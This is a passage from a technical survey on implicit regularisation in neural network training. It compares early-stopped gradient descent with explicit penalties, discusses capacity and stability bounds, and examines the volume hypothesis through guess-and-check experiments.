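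Paik and colleagues derive a related guarantee for the penalised objective. With λ = 1/(ηt) again, L(wₜ) + (λ/4)‖wₜ‖² is at most the minimum over u of L(u) + λ‖u‖², where the penalty is four times as strong.

For logistic regression on separable data, the gradient descent path and the ℓ2-regularisation path both converge in direction to the max-margin classifier. The distance between them tends to zero if the support vectors with positive coefficients span all the data and λ is chosen suitably at each time. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance grows without bound, for every choice of λ, on the signed points (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂) with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both points are support vectors, but (γ, γ₂) has a zero coefficient, so the span condition fails. The proven growth is only of order ln ln‖wₜ‖, and ‖wₜ‖ itself grows like ln t, so the growth would be too slow to see in a real run.

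### Diagonal networks follow other penalties

For the model w = u² − v² and its relatives, the penalty that early stopping matches is generally not on the ℓ2 norm of w. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) studies networks in which each weight is a product of two parameters that start near zero. It compares training with the lasso, which is regression with an ℓ1 penalty, whose coefficient here is 1/μ. The weights start at size ε, and the paper rescales training time t to s = 2t/ln(1/ε). As ε goes to 0, the average of the weights up to time s minimises the lasso objective with μ = s. The match is exact if each coordinate of μ times the lasso solution only rises or only falls as μ grows.

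The input (1, 2) with target 5 shows why the theorem concerns the average. For the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² + ‖w‖₁/μ, the lasso solution is zero up to μ = 0.1 and (0, 2.5 − 0.25/μ) after that, so w₂ grows gradually. In the network, w₂ stays near zero until s = 0.1, then jumps to 2.5 and remains there. Its average up to time s is

2.5·(s − 0.1)/s = 2.5 − 0.25/s,

which is the lasso solution. The weights at the moment of stopping are not on the lasso path until the very end.

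Berthier generated 1,000 random problems with three examples and four weights, and 76% of them met the condition. For the rest, the theorem guarantees only an approximate minimiser. In the examples Berthier plots where the condition fails, the average trajectory's objective was still less than 4% above the minimum.

Without averaging or a vanishing initialisation, the penalty to compare with early stopping is Q, the function of w that gradient flow minimises at the end of training. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, trained diagonal networks on simulated regression data and compared networks stopped at different times with regression under an explicit Q penalty. When they tuned the penalty strength to the stopping time, the two performed very similarly. This result is numerical, and they leave quantifying the correspondence to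 future work.

If the correspondence holds, the theory of penalised regression can be used to predict how stopping early affects test error. Kur and colleagues analyse ℓᵣ penalties with r from 1 to 2, and ask whether test error rises or falls as the penalty is lowered just enough for an exact fit. With an ℓ2 penalty and noisy targets, stopping slightly short of an exact fit gives lower test error. Without noise, it makes no difference to first order. With r strictly between 1 and 2, an exact fit gives lower test error, even with noise, if there are many more weights than examples and few enough of the true weights are nonzero. This advantage grows as r falls and as the true weights become sparser. With an ℓ1 penalty and noisy targets, stopping short is again better.

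Their diagonal networks had 2,000 examples and 10,000 weights, of which about 2% were nonzero. Accordingly, the test error improved more in the last stretch before an exact fit when the initialisation was smaller. So stopping a run from a small initialisation can miss much of the possible accuracy, even if the training error is already close to zero. Whether early stopping helps depends on both the norm that the initialisation selects and the true weights.

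### Measuring the penalty of a training run

No formula is known for the penalty that matches a realistic training run. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues try to estimate it from the trained weights in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). They assume the weights minimise L + R for some unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the gradient of R equals −∇L, which can be computed, so fitting R becomes a regression problem with one equation per weight.

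Rudoler and colleagues first trained deep ReLU networks with known ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, and their method recovered penalties of intermediate strength quite accurately. They then tested it on linear regression with 1,000 examples and ten weights, stopping gradient descent at step 500. The penalty that Ali and colleagues derived for early stopping is given by a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries, but one run provides only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues recovered the matrix by combining runs on ten datasets.

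They could fit only a diagonal penalty matrix from a single run. It differed from the theoretical matrix, yet minimising the loss with the fitted penalty gave exactly the early-stopped weights. A diagonal penalty has one free coefficient per weight and can match almost any weight vector, so reproducing one run's weights is weak evidence that the estimated penalty is right.

For larger networks, Rudoler and colleagues fitted a plain ℓ2 penalty, λ‖θ‖², to MNIST classifiers trained with dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. They measured the fit by the share of ‖∇L‖² that the penalty explains. For a single positive λ, this share equals the squared cosine of the angle between −∇L and θ. It was low, so the two vectors were far from parallel. Retraining from the same initialisation with the fitted penalty in place of dropout didn't recover the original test performance.

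## What controls complexity if not the parameter norm

The minimum-norm account was attractive because it would explain why overparameterised models predict new data well. If training picks a fit with small parameters, and models with small parameters can compute only a limited class of functions, then a classical theorem guarantees that the fit does about as well on new data as on the training data. Many results on squared loss undermine the premise that training picks small parameters. How much that matters depends on how small the norm has to be for the theorem to be useful.

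### What a small norm guarantees

The capacity of a class of functions is its ability to fit noise. Give n inputs random signs ε₁, …, εₙ and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with them. The average agreement is the Rademacher average of the class. For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B and inputs of length at most 1, the best w points along ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ, so the Rademacher average is

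(B/n) · E‖ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ‖ ≤ B/√n.

The inequality holds because the cross terms in the squared length average to zero, which leaves at most n.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never changes by more than the score does. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such w satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. With B = 10, 40,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a fit with zero training loss has a test loss of at most 0.108. The guarantee requires that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the new data, and that B is fixed in advance. The bound can instead cover B = 1, 2, 4 and so on at once, which only slightly enlarges the last term.

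For this purpose, a norm within a small constant factor of the minimum is enough. If training ends at twice the smallest possible norm, the middle term doubles, and four times as many examples bring it back to its original size. The factor of 2 that Vardi and Shamir proved for a ReLU neuron, and Shamir for logistic loss, is therefore nearly as useful as an exact result.

For deep networks a constant factor can cost much more. Poggio and Liao (2021), in *Explicit regularization and implicit bias in deep network classifiers trained with the square loss*, use a bound on the expected error of the form

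c₁ρR + c₂ε,

where ρ is the product of the Frobenius norms of the L weight matrices, R is the Rademacher average of the same architecture with every matrix scaled to norm 1, and ε shrinks as the number of examples grows. Multiplying all parameters by c multiplies ρ by c^L. An excess of 50% in the parameter norm raises ρ by a factor of 2.25 with two layers and 58 with ten. If R falls like 1/√n, making up for a factor of 58 takes about 3,300 times as many examples.

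A smaller bound also doesn't imply a smaller error, as Zhang and colleagues' wavelet fit on MNIST showed.

### Some other measure of complexity

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro left open which measure of complexity training kept small in their networks. Each combination of parameterisation and optimiser may minimise its own measure, which need not be the ℓ2 norm of the parameters. The best evidence for this comes from diagonal networks, where gradient flow minimises the function Q exactly, and the ℓ1 limit of Q explains why few examples suffice when the true weights are sparse. For very wide two-layer classifiers, the corresponding measure is Chizat and Bach's variation norm.

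The main obstacle to finding another complexity measure is Vardi and Shamir's theorem that, for a single ReLU neuron under squared loss, there is no informative function of the weights that gradient descent minimises on every dataset. The measure would have to depend on the data or be minimised only approximately. An approximate measure would be good enough for a capacity bound, and in their three-point example the norm was only 0.1% above its minimum. But the ℓ2 norm can't be that measure everywhere, because in the 4-by-4 matrix problem of Li and colleagues the squared parameter norm ended at about 50 times the minimum. Greedy low-rank learning describes that run much better, but nobody has found a function that it minimises in general.

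### No fixed regulariser at all

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, question whether such a measure need exist. They study stochastic convex optimisation, where each example gives a convex loss function of the weights and the aim is to minimise the average loss over the whole distribution. SGD starts at zero, makes one pass over T examples and outputs the average of its iterates. By a standard theorem, the expected loss of this output exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant divided by √T. Minimising the training loss alone can fail badly here, but minimising it with a suitable penalty succeeds. So if SGD works by implicit regularisation, this is a natural setting in which to look for the regulariser.

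Their basic construction has two weights and the loss

f(w) = ½ · min over α ≥ 0 of (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v), with v = (α, 1),

where Σ has 1 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. The loss is zero on the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0, and the zero-loss point nearest the origin is (0, 1). At the origin the closest point of the half-line, as Σ measures distance, is also (0, 1), but the gradient there is (−½, −1). Gradient flow therefore moves to the right as well as up. Once w₁ reaches ½(1 − w₂), the closest point is in the interior of the half-line, the first entry of the gradient becomes zero, and the weights move straight up. Solving the two phases gives the end point (0.19, 1).

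A second loss is half the ordinary squared distance to the full line w₂ = 1. Gradient flow on it goes straight from the origin to (0, 1). Both end points have zero loss under both functions. If gradient descent always converged to the zero-loss point with the smallest value of some regulariser r, then r would have to be equal at (0, 1) and (0.19, 1). A strongly convex r is smaller halfway between them, where both losses are also zero, so no strongly convex r can describe both runs. By adjusting the half-line and rotating the problem, Dauber and colleagues extend this to every regulariser that isn't constant away from zero, apart from some pathological ones.

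The regulariser might differ between problems, so Dauber and colleagues also let it depend on the distribution of the examples, though not on the sample. When the number of parameters is at least a constant fraction of the number of examples, they find a distribution for which no strongly convex regulariser explains how well stochastic gradient descent generalises.

For general regularisers, they consider the set of weight vectors that do at least as well as SGD's output on both the training loss and the regulariser. If the regulariser explained why SGD generalises, every vector in this set would generalise too. But they construct a distribution on which, for every regulariser and with probability at least 1/10, the set for some convex learning problem contains a vector with zero training loss and a substantial loss on new data.

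This is a demanding test because the failure may occur on a different problem from the one SGD was solving, and all members of the set might still generalise on the original problem. The result also doesn't extend to cases with many more examples than parameters. There, the training loss is close to the true loss for every vector in a ball, so limiting the weights to the ball explains generalisation well enough. It is an open question whether strongly convex regularisers also fail there. Dauber and colleagues have a partial answer in two dimensions, for losses that are convex only on average.

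The construction is also consistent with the bound of B/√n, which applies to losses that depend on the weights through a linear score w·x. Its losses can be any convex functions, and for those a limit on the norm isn't enough to control complexity in high dimensions. In the two-weight example the final norm is only 1.8% above the minimum. Gradient flow on a convex loss never gets farther from any minimiser, so the factor of 2 holds here too. The construction is therefore strong evidence against an exact, universal regulariser, but weak evidence against a small norm as the explanation in linear prediction.

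### Squared loss with weight decay

Networks trained with squared loss classify well, but the max-margin theorems for exponential-tailed losses don't apply to them. Poggio and Liao argue that normalisation and weight decay control the complexity of these networks. Batch normalisation rescales the inputs of each unit to a standard size, so the norms of the weight matrices no longer matter, except in the last layer.

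We can write the network's output as ρf, where f is the same network with every matrix scaled to norm 1. If the labels are +1 and −1, zero squared loss means ρf equals the label on every example, so every normalised margin is 1/ρ. Among perfect fits, the one with the smallest ρ therefore has the largest margin.

With a penalty λρ², gradient flow changes ρ at the rate

dρ/dt = 2Σ yᵢfᵢ − 2ρ(λ + Σ fᵢ²),

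where fᵢ is the output of f on example i. For fixed directions of the weight matrices, ρ settles at Σ yᵢfᵢ/(λ + Σ fᵢ²). If 100 examples all have a normalised margin of 0.1, this is 10 without a penalty and 9.9 with λ = 0.01. The network then outputs 0.99 instead of 1. These small remaining errors are what make the penalty useful. Without them the gradient vanishes at every perfect fit, whatever its norm, but with them it keeps turning the matrices toward larger margins.

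Poggio and Liao tested this with four-layer networks on two classes of CIFAR-10, starting with matrix norms between 0.1 and 5. Training worked best with both batch normalisation and weight decay. Without weight decay, the outcome depended strongly on the initial norm.

They also say that gradient flow from a small start should reach the fit with the smallest ρ, because ρ grows from near zero and reaches the small-norm fits first. This isn't a proof, because a fit with ρ = 5 is available only if the matrices have turned in the right direction by the time ρ reaches 5, and the equation for ρ doesn't guarantee that. On the correlated inputs of Boursier and colleagues, ReLU networks started from small weights did not reach the minimum norm, even with a small ℓ2 penalty.

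Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation either, since networks generalise without it, as Vardi points out and Zhang and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. Poggio and Liao accept that starting near zero can be enough to find a large margin, but say that weight decay makes the result reliable.

### The volume of good solutions

A more radical suggestion is that the choice of optimiser hardly matters. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until they classify every training example correctly. They explain its success by the volume hypothesis, under which weight settings that fit the training data and generalise fill far more of the parameter space than those that fit but don't generalise.

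The experiments used a convolutional network (LeNet) with more than 10,000 parameters, two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and between 2 and 32 training images. The network could fit its training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet among networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling each layer to a fixed norm, those from guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do much better without matching the losses, because random draws mostly have high losses.

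Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD reached 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while the result for guess and check didn't change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't affect its predicted classes. The large initial weights produced large scores, so the logistic loss and its gradient were tiny as soon as the network classified its training images correctly. SGD then almost stopped, leaving a small margin.

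Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These already fitted the data, but further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. When they widened the network, SGD improved and guess and check stayed about the same. When they made it deeper, guess and check got worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same. They conclude that, at least for such small training sets, width helps because of SGD and depth hurts because of the architecture.

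The sets are small because a random guess at 32 binary labels is right only about once in 4.3 billion tries. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 images and ten classes with a method from statistical physics. The method walks randomly through the weight settings, flipping a few weights at a time, and estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk becomes less likely to return to a combination each time it visits, so it also reaches the very rare settings that fit every image. Some runs took almost four weeks.

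Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network. The "random" columns show the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient training | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
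| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks with more data. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and others, who used larger training sets and found that typical solutions often did as well as SGD's or better.

The trend is less clear than the gap in percentage points makes it look. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient-trained ones with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. With mini-batches, the gap grew from 300 to 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. The gradient runs also used Adam and a special method for binary weights, so the table doesn't measure plain gradient descent.

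There is good theoretical reason to expect random solutions, meaning weight settings drawn at random from those that fit the training data, to generalise to some extent. Let p be the fraction of all weight settings that compute the target function, all of which fit the training data. A setting that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Such settings therefore make up at most about e^(−εn)/p of those that fit, so the error of a random solution is at most of order ln(1/p)/n.

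The error depends on p, the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the target, and p can be surprisingly large. Suppose that each weight takes one of q values, including 0 and 1, and that a network of width w can compute the target. A network of width W and depth D computes the same function if w neurons in each layer have the right incoming weights, whatever most of the other weights are. That fixes about wWD weights, so p is at least about q^(−wWD), and the error with n training examples is of order wWD ln q / n. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 5, wWD is 50,000, while the network has about 5,000,000 weights.

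Buzaglo and others proved a theorem of this kind in 2024, and *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to continuous weights. When weights are continuous, exact copies of the small network occupy zero volume in weight space, so the proof requires a small network that tolerates slight changes in its weights. This adds a factor of up to d, the small network's depth.

Madhow and Wang also allow wrong training labels. If a fraction c of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error of a network of width W is of order Wc, up to logarithmic factors. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under 0.1% of the labels are wrong. Both bounds grow in proportion to W, so they don't explain why wider networks often do better.

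Matrix factorisation is the clearest case in which gradient descent is needed. Guess and check draws random weights until they fit the training data. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that its generalisation falls to chance level as the width grows, and improves with depth. If A and B are random and the inner dimension of W = AB is large, each entry of W is a sum of many independent terms. The entries are then nearly independent, so the known ones give almost no information about the missing ones. But products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank 1, so the known entries constrain the rest. Gradient descent from a small initialisation can find low-rank solutions even when the factors are wide.

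Measurements near trained networks offer the volume hypothesis some support. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, describe experiments that deliberately produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set. These solutions fitted the original data but generalised poorly, and the low-loss regions around them had much smaller volumes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, similarly found that solutions that generalise badly occupy smaller volumes. However, these comparisons measure one region at a time, and many small regions could add up to a large volume. They also compare gradient descent's solutions with deliberately bad ones, whereas the guess-and-check tests compare them with typical ones.

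Pakman and colleagues also have a conceptual objection to the claim that good solutions occupy more volume. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data, so this can't be a property of the architecture alone. They prefer to say that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which helps generalisation when the target is simple.

### Whether the minimum norm would be enough

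Even if training did find the minimum-norm fit, the capacity bound would usually guarantee nothing when the labels are noisy. For example, for n orthogonal inputs of length 1 with random labels ±1, the smallest norm that fits is √n, so the term 2B/√n equals 2, which is more than the largest possible loss.

The fit can still be good. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1, one useful feature of variance 1, and 100,000 useless features whose variances add up to 1. The minimum-norm fit learns the useful weight almost exactly and uses the useless features to match the noise. The weights on the useless features have a squared norm of about 1,000, but each of these features has a variance of only 10⁻⁵, so together they add about 0.01 to the squared error on a new input. The small error in the useful weight brings the total excess error to about 0.011. B/√n is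 again about 1, so the bound is as uninformative as it is for random labels.

Bartlett and colleagues call this benign overfitting. For linear regression with light-tailed features, it occurs exactly when there are few high-variance directions and many low-variance directions with little total variance. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 equally scaled features, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives an excess error from noise alone equal to the noise variance. This fit and the benign one both have the smallest possible norm, so the difference comes from the data.

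Another way to prove generalisation is through stability. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions. Such a method must do about as well on new examples as on its training examples. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, ask when the exact minimum-norm fit is stable. They justify studying this fit by stating that gradient flow converges to it, but the theorem of Lyu and Li that they cite guarantees convergence only to a KKT point.

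They prove stability under three conditions:

- Some network whose weight matrices have norms of at most B fits the data.
- One layer of the minimum-norm network, layer k, has a weight matrix close to rank 1.
- The signal that reaches this layer along its leading direction is itself stable.

A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, and the later layers can only multiply it by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. Minimizing the norm keeps this number away from zero on the training examples, because the later layers would otherwise need large weights to produce the label. For an exactly rank-1 layer, the change in the output is at most 1 + 8B^(2L−k+1) times the change in the signal. With B = 2, L = 5 and k = 4, this factor is 1,025, so the early layers must be very stable for the result to be useful. El Harzli and colleagues assume this stability and leave its proof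 open.

Without the low-rank layer, the conclusion can fail. In one counterexample, the inputs (½, 0) and (¼, 0) have label +1, and (0, 1/10) has label −1. A three-layer network trained on (½, 0) and (0, 1/10) outputs 1 at (½, 0). If (¼, 0) replaces (½, 0) in the training set, the minimum-norm network must double its slope, so it outputs 2 at (½, 0). The signal along the second layer's leading direction doesn't change.

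However, the predicted class is the same in both cases, and the example has only two training points. In a sample of 20 from the same distribution, the chance that any of its three points is missing is about 0.6%, and a network that fits all three makes no errors on that distribution. The counterexample shows that the low-rank condition can't simply be dropped from the theorem, but not that minimum-norm networks are unstable on large datasets. Still, a proof that needs low rank in addition to minimum norm is in tension with Poggio and Liao's conjecture that rank plays no role in generalisation.

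### What each choice contributes

The table separates five choices that affect which solution a run finds.

| Choice | What it affects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Whether the influence of the start fades | For linear models it disappears in the limit under logistic loss on separable data, but not under squared loss |
| Parameterisation | Which functions count as simple | On the signed point (1, 2), a plain linear classifier tends to the direction (1, 2) and a two-layer diagonal network to (0, 1) |
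| Initialisation | Where between the kernel and rich regimes a run falls, and how far it gets | A smaller start raised SGD from 83.6% to 96.3% in the experiment of Peleg and Hein |
| Optimiser | The geometry in which the margin or distance counts | On the same signed point, sign-based descent on a linear classifier tends to (1, 1) instead of (1, 2) |
| Stopping time | How much of the limiting behaviour appears | In the modular addition task of Lyu, Jin and colleagues, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% long after the network had fitted its training data |
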